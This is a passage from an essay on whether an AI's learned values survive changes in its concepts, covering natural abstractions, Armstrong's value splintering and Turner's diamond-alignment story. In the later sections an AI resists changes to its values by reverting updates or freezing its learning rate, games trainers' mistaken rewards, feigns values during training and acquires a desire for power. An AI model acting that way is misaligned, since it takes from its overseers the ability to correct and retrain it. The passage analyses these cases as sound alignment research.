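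Few real concepts satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when the conditions do. They measure the error as the remaining uncertainty about the latent, in bits. In one calculation, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

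Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, where the two batches may well have different majorities. The guarantee is an average over cases, weighted by how likely they are. An agent's actions can make rare cases common, so a translation with a small average error might still fail badly in the situations the agent brings about.

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but people and AIs often change their ontologies because the old one made bad predictions. For example, the corridor models disagree about whether three steps right from the left end will take the agent to the other end. Wentworth and Lorell's result requires agreement only about X₁ and X₂, which can be a small part of what the agents observe, so it can still cover whatever the old model got right.

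A concept may also stop being natural when the agent meets new cases. The girl whose idea of family divided had once lived with all her blood relatives and no one else, so she could identify her family by either household or blood. Then her parents adopted a boy, who lived with her but was not related to her by blood.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem leaves open how many concepts meet its conditions. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth had already proposed that a great many human concepts are natural in a similar sense. According to the hypothesis, a short summary of most physical systems contains everything that matters far away from them. A gear consists of a vast number of jiggling atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. The hypothesis also holds that these summaries are the concepts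 people use in everyday thought, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth described it as an empirical claim that still needed testing.

Some commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* were sceptical because human cultures and academic fields differ in their concepts even though human brains are alike. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, though it might not exist. The navigators in turn had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. Another commenter thought "tree" was more likely to be a natural concept than "justice", which may depend heavily on instincts from our particular evolutionary history.

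Wentworth replied that minds need not all use the same natural concepts. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claimed that natural concepts are distinct from one another, so two people who both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones without realising it. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend but less reassuring about values, since an agent could move to an ontology that doesn't use a concept it once cared about.

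In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers what would follow if the hypothesis failed. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept might be so long in an AI's internal language that the AI couldn't hold it. He gave a chance of around 10–20% that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent sceptic, was basically right about this. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected larger differences in concepts that depend on how the thinker works, such as "easy to understand", and he thought human values were largely of this kind.

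If he is right, the concepts most likely to translate are not the ones that matter most to people, so the hypothesis would be more useful for an AI that values diamonds than for one that values kindness. A later section describes evidence from trained networks about how similar their concepts are.

### Having a translation and using it

Even if a concept translates perfectly, the agent may not use the translation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a certain function exists, but someone still has to find it. They acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate would have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents.

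The agent's decisions would also have to depend on the translated value. De Blanc can assume this because a programmer composes U with φ and the agent then maximises U∘φ. Agents in shard theory have no such step. Suppose reward has strengthened a neural-network routine that responds to an internal signal for "diamond". If further learning replaces that signal with several more precise ones, a researcher might be able to reconstruct the old signal exactly from them. But the routine will not respond unless something in the network also reconstructs the old signal and passes it to the routine.

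An agent can also have a concept and use it only for prediction. An anthropologist may learn to identify everything a community holds sacred without holding any of it sacred herself. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expected AIs to represent human values explicitly, because this helps to predict people, but saw little reason for the AIs' own values to be related to human values.

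People often carry a value over to new concepts without apparent effort. Wentworth mentions that when people saw under a microscope that wood was made of cells, they didn't conclude that trees were something else. Presumably those who loved trees kept loving them. The theorem may help explain why this was possible, since the new biology still contained trees, but it doesn't explain why their affection carried over to the new concept of a tree.

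### One map for each shard

A single translation might work for all of an agent's values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) represents a person's values as a list of features, each with a weight. The value of a course of events is the sum of each feature's amount times its weight. The paper also defines a linear ontology translation, which recovers one set of features from another by taking weighted sums. This translation applies to the features themselves, so it doesn't depend on how much anyone cares about each one. An agent could come to care more about honesty and less about comfort without having to translate either concept again.

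Shards may not share a translation in this way. They form at different times and around different concepts, and shard theory doesn't require a central record of how the old concepts correspond to the new ones. Each shard might respond to whatever in the new world model most resembles what used to activate it.

For example, suppose the agent in the four-cell corridor has two equally strong shards, one that values the second cell and one that values the third. In the longer corridor, each shard could locate its cell by counting from either end. The table shows the total utility of the three middle cells for each combination of these choices, and for the case where both shards use de Blanc's φ.

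| How the shards find their cells | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use de Blanc's φ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both count from the left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both count from the right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second-cell shard from the left, third-cell shard from the right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second-cell shard from the right, third-cell shard from the left | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the old corridor, the agent could never satisfy both shards at once because it couldn't be in two cells. In the last row it can, because one shard's old second cell and the other's old third cell both translate to the new third cell. The agent would then prefer that cell to every other. In the row above, the new third cell satisfies neither shard. The strengths of the shards and the facts about the corridor are the same throughout, so knowing both isn't enough to predict where the agent would go.

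Activation contexts need translating too, and this can weaken a value further. Suppose a shard is active only when the agent is in the old second cell, where it makes the agent want to stay. Under de Blanc's φ, the new third cell counts as half a match for the old second cell. If that makes the shard half active there, and the value it assigns to staying is also halved, its influence falls to about a quarter. A value that was always active would keep half its influence there.

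It would help if an agent could match its old and new concepts all at once, so that every shard could rely on the same correspondence. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation offers some hope of this. In *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski explains it with an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The best arrangement minimizes the text clerks have to fetch, so shared information, such as the basics of differential equations, tends to get its own notebook. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect arrangements of the same information must approximately correspond. His result covers a whole system of smaller concepts, and *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is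 a special case of it.

Demski cautions that a nearly perfect arrangement isn't always possible and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. The correspondence is also looser for individual concepts. An agent can recover a narrow concept from its counterpart only with the help of the broader concepts above it, so a shard that could no longer identify diamonds might need the agent's new concept of minerals to do so again.

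## When one value splits into rival versions

De Blanc's method always returns a single translated goal, so an agent in the longer corridor would not learn from it that "one step from the left end" and "two steps from the right end" had become different goals. Stuart Armstrong wanted agents to notice when this happens. He argues for studying how one imperfect model replaces another, because an idealised learner can go through the change without treating it as special. AIXI, for example, would move from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation.

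### Models and refactorings

Armstrong describes a model as M = (F, E, Q). F is its set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. E is the set of environments where the model is valid, each specified by the values of its features. For Newtonian mechanics, E would contain slow objects in weak gravity. Q gives probabilities of the form Q(E₁ | E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are sets of environments, so someone who knows some features can infer others.

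When an agent moves to a new model, M∗ = (F∗, E∗, Q∗), a map q links new environments to old ones. Every old environment must have at least one new counterpart, and it may have several. A chemist who adopts the van der Waals equation adds a feature for the space that the molecules take up, and q simply forgets it. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure both map to "a litre of gas". To compare the two models, we restate the new one's predictions in the old terms:

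Q∗₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q∗(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of new environments that q sends to E₁. The new model is a refinement if Q∗₀ is at least as good as Q, by some standard of accuracy or simplicity.

Now suppose the agent's goal is a reward function R, defined on the old environments. A refactoring of R is a reward function R∗ on the new environments such that

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗))

for every new environment e∗ that q maps to an old one. This resembles de Blanc's U∘φ, but his φ gives every new state some counterpart, whereas q can leave out environments that the old model didn't cover. In those environments the equation doesn't restrict R∗ at all, so many different goals can be refactorings of the same old one.

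### Ten red spheres or ten blue cubes

Armstrong's main example comes from Yudkowsky. A factory handles rubes, which are smooth red cubes, and bleggs, which are furry blue eggs. A robot earns a reward for each rube it collects. Its first model has only one feature, colour, so its goal is to collect red things. Then it learns about shape. Every red object in its training was a cube and every cube was red, so it can restate the goal in several ways. The table compares five of them, first on a training scene with six rubes and four bleggs, and then on a choice that never came up in training.

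| Restated goal | Training scene | Ten red spheres | Ten blue cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count red things | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Count cubes | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Average the two counts | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Count only red cubes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Double the number of cubes, then subtract the number of red things | 6 | −10 | 20 |

All five goals agree on any mixture of rubes and bleggs. In the new choice, a robot that counts red things takes the spheres, and one that counts cubes takes the cubes. A robot that averages is indifferent, and so is one that counts only red cubes, though it would trade either pile for a single rube. The last goal treats redness as a defect, which training could never reveal because each rube earns 2 for its shape and loses 1 for its colour, leaving the usual reward of 1. Even if the robot saw only a patch of red, it would infer that the object was a cube and expect a reward of 1.

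The old goal doesn't cover the spheres. The colour-only model could represent them as ten red things, but its environments included only the training scenes, so q doesn't map the spheres to anything.

*Concept Extrapolation*, by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), argues that nearly all human concepts are, like "rube", labels for features that usually occur together. The only exceptions it allows are concepts that people can formalise mathematically. The paper uses death as an example. Doctors once defined it as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay followed. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and restart it, so an AI police officer using the old definition would arrest surgeons for killing patients who survived.

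### New features that don't split a goal

An agent can learn new features without its goal splintering, because a goal splinters only when the new model allows features to occur separately. If the robot learns about shape but its new model gives red spheres and blue cubes a probability of zero, the five goals agree in every environment the robot considers possible. The goal also stays intact if the robot learns to distinguish red from reddish-purple and all the reddish-purple objects turn out to be rubes.

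The features an agent needs to tell apart depend on what else it has seen. In the interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong described to Daniel Filan a simple image-classification task in which each picture shows either one handwritten zero above another or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use any of hundreds, such as the upper left curve of one zero. If the program also sees unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it will need different distinctions. These extra pictures don't show which answer is correct, but they determine which versions of the goal are worth considering.

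Armstrong thinks a concept in physics often has only one plausible successor when the theory changes. For example, energy before relativity has a recognisable successor afterwards. But he says temperature has two, the quantity that physicists define and the way warmth feels to us. An agent that wanted to keep a room warm might therefore have to choose between the thermometer reading and the comfort of the people inside, which can differ when the air is humid.

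### What makes a refactoring natural

The definition of a refactoring so far is too permissive. Suppose the robot's new model contains one extra object, an ordinary rube. "Count red things, except that one" agrees with the old goal on every training scene, so it is a refactoring, but it conflicts with "count red things". By this standard, any new object would split any goal into rival versions, and so would running the training for a few more seconds.

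Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, roughly those that are simple to state in the new features and close to the old goal on the old cases. A goal splinters when several natural refactorings disagree on new cases. He doesn't specify how simple or how close they must be, and suggests treating both naturalness and splintering as matters of degree.

How "natural" a version of a value is depends on how simple it is, which depends on the features in the model. Armstrong points out that it matters whether a new feature is "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperature". The goal of keeping a room at the standard temperature is simpler to state with the second. The new ontology therefore affects which versions of an old value are serious candidates, and two agents that know the same facts could split the same value differently if their models use different features.

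The simplest version may also be wrong. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave these alone, but "sort all the rubes except that one" looks just like the contrived rule above. The exception stops looking contrived once the robot has a concept of an exhibit, so an agent with too few concepts may dismiss an exception it should make.

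Filan raised a similar worry about new features, which appear all the time. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is almost always longer than it has ever been. Perhaps someone who wants a high bank balance will want a low one when the chain reaches a certain length. Armstrong agreed that concepts are constantly splintering in this sense, but he would ignore such reversals without evidence, such as the person's plans to cash out then. He also conceded that people use judgment to decide which new features are relevant. The formalism doesn't replace that judgment, and Armstrong wasn't sure it would be useful as anything more than a tool for thinking.

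### Why the order of learning matters

Refactoring is transitive. If R₂ refactors R₁ and R₃ refactors R₂, then R₃ refactors R₁, because each step preserves the earlier verdicts. Natural refactoring is not always transitive, so two robots with the same training can end up with the same world model but different values.

Suppose one robot leaves the factory before it learns about shape. It extends its colour-only model to the wider world, where it counts the red spheres it finds as red things. When it later learns about shape, its old cases already include the spheres, with a reward of 10 for a pile of ten. "Count cubes" gives that pile 0, so it is no longer a refactoring, and the robot's value is clearly about colour.

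Another robot learns about shape while it is still in the factory, where colour and shape always go together. When it meets the red spheres, both versions of the goal fit everything it has seen, so its goal splinters.

| | Robot that leaves first | Robot that learns about shape first |
|---|---|---|
| Model after the first step | Colour only, whole world | Colour and shape, factory only |
| Verdict on ten red spheres after the first step | 10 | None, as it hasn't met any |
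| Final model | Colour and shape, whole world | Colour and shape, whole world |
| Natural versions of the goal at the end | Count red things | Count red things, or count cubes |

Nothing in the training favoured colour over shape. The first robot's value is settled only because colour was the one concept it had when it met the spheres. Armstrong therefore recommends that an AI check for splintering by comparing its current model directly with the training environment, rather than with the latest in a chain of refactorings. That comparison would show that "count cubes" also fits the training.

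That is good advice if the goal stands for what a designer wanted, since the designer may have meant cubes all along. It is less clearly right for an agent trying to be true to its own values. A person who has cared about something for years might reasonably see those years as part of the value, rather than as an accident to correct by returning to its childhood version.

### Newton's "mass"

The philosopher Hartry Field discussed a similar split in the meaning of a word in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newtonian physicists believed that momentum equals mass times velocity, and that an object's mass is the same whoever measures it. According to special relativity, no single quantity fits both beliefs. An object's proper mass, m, is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity doesn't give the momentum. Its relativistic mass does give the momentum,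 but varies with the object's speed v relative to the observer:

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. For a one-kilogram object moving at 30 kilometres per second, about the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two masses differ by around five parts in a billion. At 80% of the speed of light, the proper mass is still one kilogram and the relativistic mass is 1.67 kilograms. Newton and his successors dealt with slow objects, so their use of the word, like the robot's training, didn't distinguish between the candidates. Field concluded that there was no fact of the matter about which one "mass" had denoted, and that it had partially denoted each of them.

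Even so, some of what Newton said about mass is determinate. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field applies the same argument to "heavier than" as it was used before Newton, when nobody distinguished mass from weight. A 60-kilogram rock on the Moon has more mass than a 20-kilogram rock on Earth but weighs less. Field would say there is no fact about which of them was "heavier" in the old sense. But if one rock has both more mass and more weight than another, it is determinately heavier. A splintered value could work the same way, with firm verdicts wherever its rival versions agree, so our robot can still be sure that ten rubes are better than nine.

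Other philosophers think such indeterminacy is rarer. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that theoretical definitions are imprecise but argues that this doesn't usually make a term's reference indeterminate. A physicist might object that relativistic mass was never a serious candidate. Yang (2021), in *Do Kuhn's Cases of the Theory-Change …*, quotes a 1948 letter in which Einstein advised against using the concept, and argues that the extra factor belongs with the measurement of time, not with mass. Yang still keeps a version of Field's conclusion, because relativity combines energy and momentum in a single quantity that contains both masses. If a value can split, later learning might likewise eliminate one version or reveal that both belong to something larger.

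The example also casts some doubt on the exemption for mathematical concepts. Newton's "mass" appeared in exact equations, and it still had two successors.

It matters for an agent whether Field is right that there is no fact to find. Some philosophers hold that vague words have precise boundaries that we can never discover, and they would presumably say the same about "mass". An agent that took this view of its own value would treat a split as uncertainty and might keep looking for the true version. If there is no such fact, more evidence about the past won't help, and the agent has to decide. Armstrong similarly says that an AI should ask for more feedback when people haven't described their preferences in enough detail, but that feedback won't be enough when the preferences themselves are underdefined. In a talk, *"Generalised" models*, he illustrates strong but underdefined preferences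 with a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose loyalties would have conflicted within a few years.

Field suspects that our own words are also indeterminate in ways we can't yet see. Newton split "heavier than", Einstein later split "more massive than", and future physicists may split our terms again. The same could be true of values, so an agent's values may seem clear only because it lacks the concepts that would divide them.

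### Shards with different successors

Armstrong's formalism concerns explicit reward functions, and applying it to shards is speculative. A shard doesn't choose among refactorings. Suppose reward has strengthened a circuit that responds 70% to redness and 30% to being a cube. The agent will value ten red spheres at 7 and ten blue cubes at 3, though its training didn't favour colour over shape. Splintering describes what the training left open, but the circuit's weights already determine what the agent will do. The agent may notice a problem only if it reflects and finds that nothing in its history justifies those weights.

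Two shards that shared a concept can also come to depend on different successor concepts. Suppose our robot has learned both to collect rubes and to avoid crushing them. After it learns about shape, the collecting shard might respond to colour and the protective shard to shape. The robot would then collect red spheres without minding whether it crushed them, and step around blue cubes it didn't want to collect. Neither shard has split, since each has a single clear successor, but the two no longer apply to the same set of objects.

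A speaker is under some pressure to use a word consistently. Field notes that the interpretations of different words can depend on one another, and someone who decides that "mass" means proper mass will normally use it that way in every sentence. No comparable pressure keeps shards consistent with one another, at least before the agent reflects. The order of learning could make such splits more likely, since one shard might have formed when the robot saw only colour, and the other after it began to notice shape.

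A shard's activation context and its content may even end up with different successors. Suppose the collecting shard becomes active when the robot sees something red but steers it towards cubes. The shard then has no influence on the robot's choice when it sees only ten red spheres, which activate the shard but give it nothing to steer towards, or only ten blue cubes, which don't activate it. If someone puts a single rube beside the blue cubes, the shard activates and the robot goes after all eleven objects. An observer might think the robot had suddenly acquired a new value.

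### Asking people and acting cautiously

Armstrong calls the response to splintering "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept to a new model while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. He proposes that an AI generate the candidate goals, such as "count red things" and "count cubes", and then ask people which one they meant. People have limited time to answer such questions, and a good time to ask is when a goal splinters.

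If the AI can't get an answer, it should be more conservative the more its goal has splintered. One of Armstrong's suggestions is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the candidate goals. Suppose the robot can make ten objects, each either a red sphere or a blue cube. If it makes ten of one kind, one of the goals scores 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Its best option is five of each, for a total of log 5 + log 5 = log 25. But if it can also make rubes, which count towards both goals, ten of them score log 10 + log 10 = log 100. The rule therefore favours familiar objects if the robot can make them, and a compromise between the new ones if it can't.

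This works only if the candidates are compatible. Filan pointed out that no compromise is possible between wanting a high bank balance and wanting a low one. Armstrong acknowledged that his method fails for directly opposed goals, and called it more of a placeholder than a full method. He expects such oppositions to be rare because the evidence seldom supports them. The result also depends on which candidates the AI includes. If a robot gave weight to the goal of maximizing twice the number of cubes minus the number of red things, it would have a reason to avoid red spheres, so this approach still requires deciding which candidates are natural.

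An AI must also notice that its goal has splintered. Armstrong's approach has an advantage here because it can detect distinctions that nobody considered during training. Suppose the robot later discovers that all the rubes in the factory contained palladium, but many outside contain vanadium. By checking its new model against the training scenes, it can find that "count rubes" and "count things with palladium in them" gave the same count in the factory but no longer do.

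But it can't do this until it has learned about the metals. Holtman's warning also applies here: uncertainty measures won't catch every dangerous case. Armstrong replied that detection was a matter of degree. A detector that checked one value at a time would also find nothing wrong with the robot that collects red things and protects cubes, because each of its shards has only one successor. One commenter suggested that the human counterpart of a splintered goal is feeling torn, but that robot might never feel torn unless it had to crush a blue cube to reach a red sphere.

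Even if an AI can reliably detect that a value has split, it still has to work out what to do next. Another researcher was cautiously optimistic about detecting splits but much less sure how an AI should ask people about them. A program that classifies images can show people two pictures, but an advanced AI's concepts may be too complicated for anyone to interpret. The AI could use its intelligence to find a good way to ask if it was motivated to learn what people wanted, but the safeguard would then depend on the motivation it was supposed to protect.

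People may not know the answer either. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as another label for features that usually go together, including contentment, certain brain chemicals, genuine smiles, and saying "I am happy" in surveys. Happy beings have also always been biological, with a continuous identity. Armstrong is confident that being made of carbon isn't essential to happiness, and that a statue of a happy person isn't happy. But he doesn't think there is already a right answer for a being with no continuous experience or sense of identity. He thinks people would have to choose whether to call it happy.

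## The argument that familiar concepts keep values steady

The robot in the rube factory ended up with rival goals because nothing in its training separated colour from shape. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner describes training that he hopes would give an AI a clearer value, and explains why that value might survive much later learning. His account is the strongest case for expecting learned values to extend to new concepts.

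In the story, an AI starts to care about diamonds while it is still fairly simple, and keeps caring about them as it becomes far more intelligent. Turner chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. He allows the AI to kill everyone along the way because he is only testing whether it ends up making diamonds. He claims only that something like the story could work, not that events will follow it in detail.

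His argument has four premises. The AI's world model already contains a concept of diamonds before any reward. Early rewards tie its decisions to that concept and not to something like shininess. Later rewards keep reinforcing the same concept, so newer concepts don't displace it. Finally, once the AI can foresee how learning will change it, it protects the concept, because losing the concept would mean fewer diamonds.

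### A concept that comes before the reward

Before it receives any reward, the AI in Turner's story learns to predict a large dataset with more about diamonds than usual. It then learns to control a body by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects the AI to form a concept of diamonds much like ours, partly because of the natural abstraction hypothesis and partly because those people's behaviour depends on their concept of a diamond.

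One commenter thought Turner vastly overestimated how natural the concept of a diamond is. Wentworth granted that the AI would probably have this concept, but said that a value also needs a concept of what to do about diamonds, such as approaching or producing them. The AI would have to build this out of simpler concepts, much as we build a sentence out of words. Wentworth thought the important factor was how long that sentence would be compared with the sentences for goals that nobody intended.

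Turner replied that imitation would already have taught the AI how to approach things. It would only need a link from "there is a diamond nearby" to its approach routines, which wouldn't even require a concept of itself. This is a good answer for approaching diamonds, but producing them requires a more complex thought, and Turner agreed that nothing in his training plan directly rewards producing them. He still expected the AI's desire to acquire diamonds to lead it to produce them. He pointed out that he thinks it would be cool to surround a star with solar collectors, though nobody has ever rewarded him for doing it.

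### Tying decisions to diamonds

When the AI walks up to a diamond and gets a reward, many changes to its network would make it more likely to approach a diamond again. Turner expects learning to favour changes that build on what the network already represents. If the AI has a strong internal signal for diamonds, connecting that signal to its approach routines takes a smaller adjustment than building a new and complicated rule. He cites research suggesting that networks learn fastest in directions similar to what they have already learned.

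Besides penalising the AI for approaching sapphires and other objects, researchers could look inside the network to see which signals a diamond activates, then change the scene until only the diamond signal separates rewarded cases from penalised ones. They could also put a written label under the diamond to strengthen the signal. They would do all this early, while the AI reacts almost by reflex and knows nothing about its training, so it can't pretend to like diamonds to keep some other value.

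Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected this to go wrong unless the trainers were very careful. He predicted that the AI would acquire goals about glittering things, stones cut in particular styles, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why the AI would have these goals instead of a diamond goal rather than alongside one. His story requires a strong diamond-shard, but it still works if the AI also has weaker shards about glitter. Turner agreed that the diamond-shard might not form properly and called this one of his main worries, but he thought fairly simple measures would probably solve it.

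Turner's answer is fairly convincing for glitter. Sapphires glitter too, so an AI that went after glittering things would often get penalties. But showing the AI other objects doesn't rule out that it just wants to be near diamonds, because the reward is for coming near one. Wanting diamonds to exist and wanting to be near them would lead to the same behaviour in every trial, whatever else was in the room.

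### When the trainers make mistakes

Wentworth thought the story's main flaw was that it relied on accurate rewards. If the trainers sometimes mistake an imitation for a diamond and reward the AI for approaching it, a concept that covers both diamonds and imitations good enough to fool most people fits the rewards better than the concept of a diamond. Wentworth thought an AI might well have this broader concept before training starts, since people use both kinds of stone in similar jewellery.

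Turner first considered trainers who reward the AI for 99% of cut gems but only 90% of uncut ones. He expected this to produce at most a mild preference for cut gems. Wentworth answered that missed rewards are usually harmless, and that the dangerous mistake is to reward something the trainers don't want. Turner still wasn't very worried. He thought the AI might come to value both diamonds and things that look like them, but that many of its other rewards, such as those for collecting diamonds in a video game, would do little to strengthen a shard about convincing imitations.

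The damage from a few mistakes depends on how the effects of rewards combine. As an invented example, suppose an AI gets rewards for approaching 990 real diamonds. It also meets ten imitations, two of which fool the trainers. The table compares three shards that start out equally strong. In one version, each reward adds a point to every shard that favoured the approach, and each penalty takes a point away. In the other, each reward doubles the shard's strength and each penalty halves it.

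| What the shard responds to | Points gained, if rewards add | Strength relative to the diamond-shard, if rewards multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Real diamonds | 990 | 1 |
| Anything that looks like a diamond | 984 | 1/64 |
| Real diamonds, and imitations that fool the trainers | 992 | 4 |

If rewards add, the three shards end up with almost equal influence. If they multiply, two mistakes in a thousand trials make the last shard four times as strong as the diamond-shard. If all ten imitations had fooled the trainers, it would be 1,024 times as strong.

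Wentworth expected something like multiplication, while Turner guessed it was closer to addition. Turner conceded that his particular story would probably fail even without mistakes if Wentworth was right, though he thought a revised version might work. Wentworth later said his objection didn't depend on this exact rule. For example, long training on varied data might also favour whichever concept fits the rewards best.

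Pope argued that an AI was unlikely to end up caring about the labelling process itself, because the hidden cause of one's rewards is hard to discover. People learn that they have reward circuits only by reading neuroscience, and they don't usually pursue the activation of those circuits. Wentworth replied that the AI would need to learn only simple patterns in the trainers' mistakes. He gave the example of a robot that learned from human feedback to hold its grabber in front of a ball, which looked to people like grasping it.

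Another reply in the discussion was that the AI would learn many shards, each with a slightly different idea of a diamond. The AI might prefer polished gems to giant slabs of pure diamond, because people tend to think of diamonds as ornaments. Wentworth didn't find this reassuring, because a group of similar shards could jointly control the AI's behaviour, and imperfect concepts often fail in the same situations.

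After the exchange, Turner said he was slightly more worried about mistakes than before. He withdrew the word "perfectly" from his claim that the presence of a diamond would perfectly separate the cases where the AI should approach from those where it shouldn't, saying that his argument didn't need it. He also proposed that the desired value would weaken smoothly as mistakes became more common. Which of them is right depends largely on how networks learn, and arguments alone can't settle that.

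### Credit as protection

Even if the AI starts out with the right value, that value could drift as the AI learns. In Turner's story, the AI predicts its observations throughout training, so it keeps forming more advanced concepts, some of which might divide up the world in ways people would find alien. The value could drift if the AI began to use one of these in place of its concept of a diamond.

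Turner thinks credit assignment would prevent this. Every task in training ends near a diamond, whether the AI has been playing chess or finding its way through a maze. If the AI knows from the start that a diamond is at the end of the maze, its diamond concept helps cause its effort, and the reward further strengthens that concept's influence. A newer concept gets little credit because the old one already produces the rewarded behavior. Turner calls this "job security" for the diamond concept.

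A simplified learning rule illustrates how an old concept might keep nearly all the credit for a reward because it came first. Suppose the AI predicts its reward by adding up the weights of the concepts that apply to a stone, and after each trial it corrects any error by changing those weights by equal amounts. A real diamond brings a reward of 1. The AI has already given its old concept a weight of 0.9 when a new concept appears with a weight of 0. If both concepts apply to every stone from then on, they share the remaining error of 0.1, and the weights settle at 0.95 and 0.05. If the AI had acquired both concepts at the start, each would have ended up with a weight of 0.5.

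This protection lasts only while every stone the AI meets fits both concepts or neither. If the AI starts to meet stones that fit only one, and the reward always goes with the new concept, the weights will move towards 0 for the old concept and 1 for the new one, however strong the old one was. So credit assignment can protect a concept from rivals that match the rewards equally well, but not from one that matches them better. If the trainers regularly reward imitations, credit assignment will favour the wrong concept.

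Soares also argued that an AI that only has to walk up to diamonds won't become very intelligent, so it needs other tasks that require thought. He expected the rewards for those tasks to strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner didn't mind the AI acquiring some such values. In his story, the diamond-shard still gains the most because diamonds are present whenever a reward arrives, while chess and mazes are present only some of the time. But careful planning also helps to earn most of those rewards, so the same reasoning suggests that goals connected with planning could become strong too, and Turner's AI does acquire one such goal, a desire for power.

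Another commenter doubted that early learning has such lasting effects in large networks. Each update changes a very large network only slightly, so the effects of different updates may add up, and their order may matter little. Such a network might come close to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which supports every hypothesis that fits the evidence and doesn't favour the one it learned first. The commenter acknowledged that larger networks usually learn from more data, which might make the order matter again. Successful shards might also take over parts of the network that less successful ones would have needed to grow, which would help Turner's case.

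Still, this commenter found it "too good to be true" that real learning would fall short of the Bayesian ideal in exactly the ways a designer needs. Turner replied that this was no reason to think it wouldn't work. Some people seem to learn in ways that have these useful properties, so other effective learners might too.

Turner cites some evidence about early learning. *Let's Agree to Agree*, an experimental study, found that networks with different designs learned to classify the same examples in a similar order on every real dataset tested. Turner adds that crows reach developmental milestones in basically the same order as human babies. This is some reason to think that early training will go similarly in small and large networks, which would make experiments on small ones more informative. However, the study was about classification, not values, and the shared order disappeared on some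 artificial datasets the researchers constructed. The study also doesn't show whether what a network learns first still controls its behavior later.

A precise theory of how shards gain and lose strength would help settle these disagreements. Turner wrote in 2022 that such a theory was probably necessary, and it still seems to be missing. MATS's *Team Shard* describes the group he leads at a training programme for AI safety researchers. The group invites theory-minded applicants to help formalise shard theory, but most of its listed work is on practical techniques, such as changing a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity.

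### An agent that protects its own concept

One commenter on Turner's story suspected that credit assignment might not stop the AI from moving to increasingly alien concepts. In that case, only the AI's own wish to keep its concept of a diamond could prevent this shift. Turner agreed that this was possible. If so, much depends on how early the AI can act on that wish.

After the AI in the story begins to reflect, it eventually learns that further training can change its values. If it considers a plan that would make it care less about diamonds, it can predict that the plan would lead to fewer diamonds, so its diamond-shard weighs against the plan. Turner suggests that the AI could test an update on a copy of itself, return to an earlier version if something went wrong, or temporarily set its learning rate to zero so that a harmful update had no effect.

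Self-protection might also limit the damage from the trainers' mistakes. One commenter pointed out that if the AI values diamonds before it learns that the trainers reward some imitations, it has a reason to avoid the imitations so that its values don't change. Wentworth thought an AI would learn the pattern of mistakes long before it was sophisticated enough to control its own training. The commenter replied that it wouldn't need sophistication, because it could just keep pursuing diamonds. That seems right if the AI can tell diamonds from imitations at least as well as its trainers can. If it can't, it will mistake the imitations for diamonds and get rewarded for approaching them.

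Foreseeing a change isn't always enough to prevent it. One commenter said they sometimes open a web page even when they think it will be a bad influence. An AI could also inspect an update and find nothing wrong, because the update affects its values only in unusual conditions. The commenter's admittedly unrealistic example was an AI that stops pursuing diamonds whenever it sees something red.

The AI would regard all of these changes as losses if it noticed them. A further objection is that a concept could change gradually, with the AI approving of every step. This objection doesn't come from Turner or his critics.

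Suppose the AI compares each stone with a prototype, its idea of a typical diamond. If the stone is at a distance d from the prototype, on some scale of difference, the AI values it at

1 − (d/10)²

so that a perfect match is worth 1 and a stone at a distance of 10 is worth nothing. Now suppose that an update would make the AI 2% more productive but also move its prototype by one unit, and that it will make stones that match the new prototype. By its present concept, each of those stones is worth 0.99, and there will be 1.02 times as many of them. The total is about 1.01, so the AI expects a gain of about 1% and accepts the update. It then judges the next update by the new prototype, and again expects a gain of about 1%.

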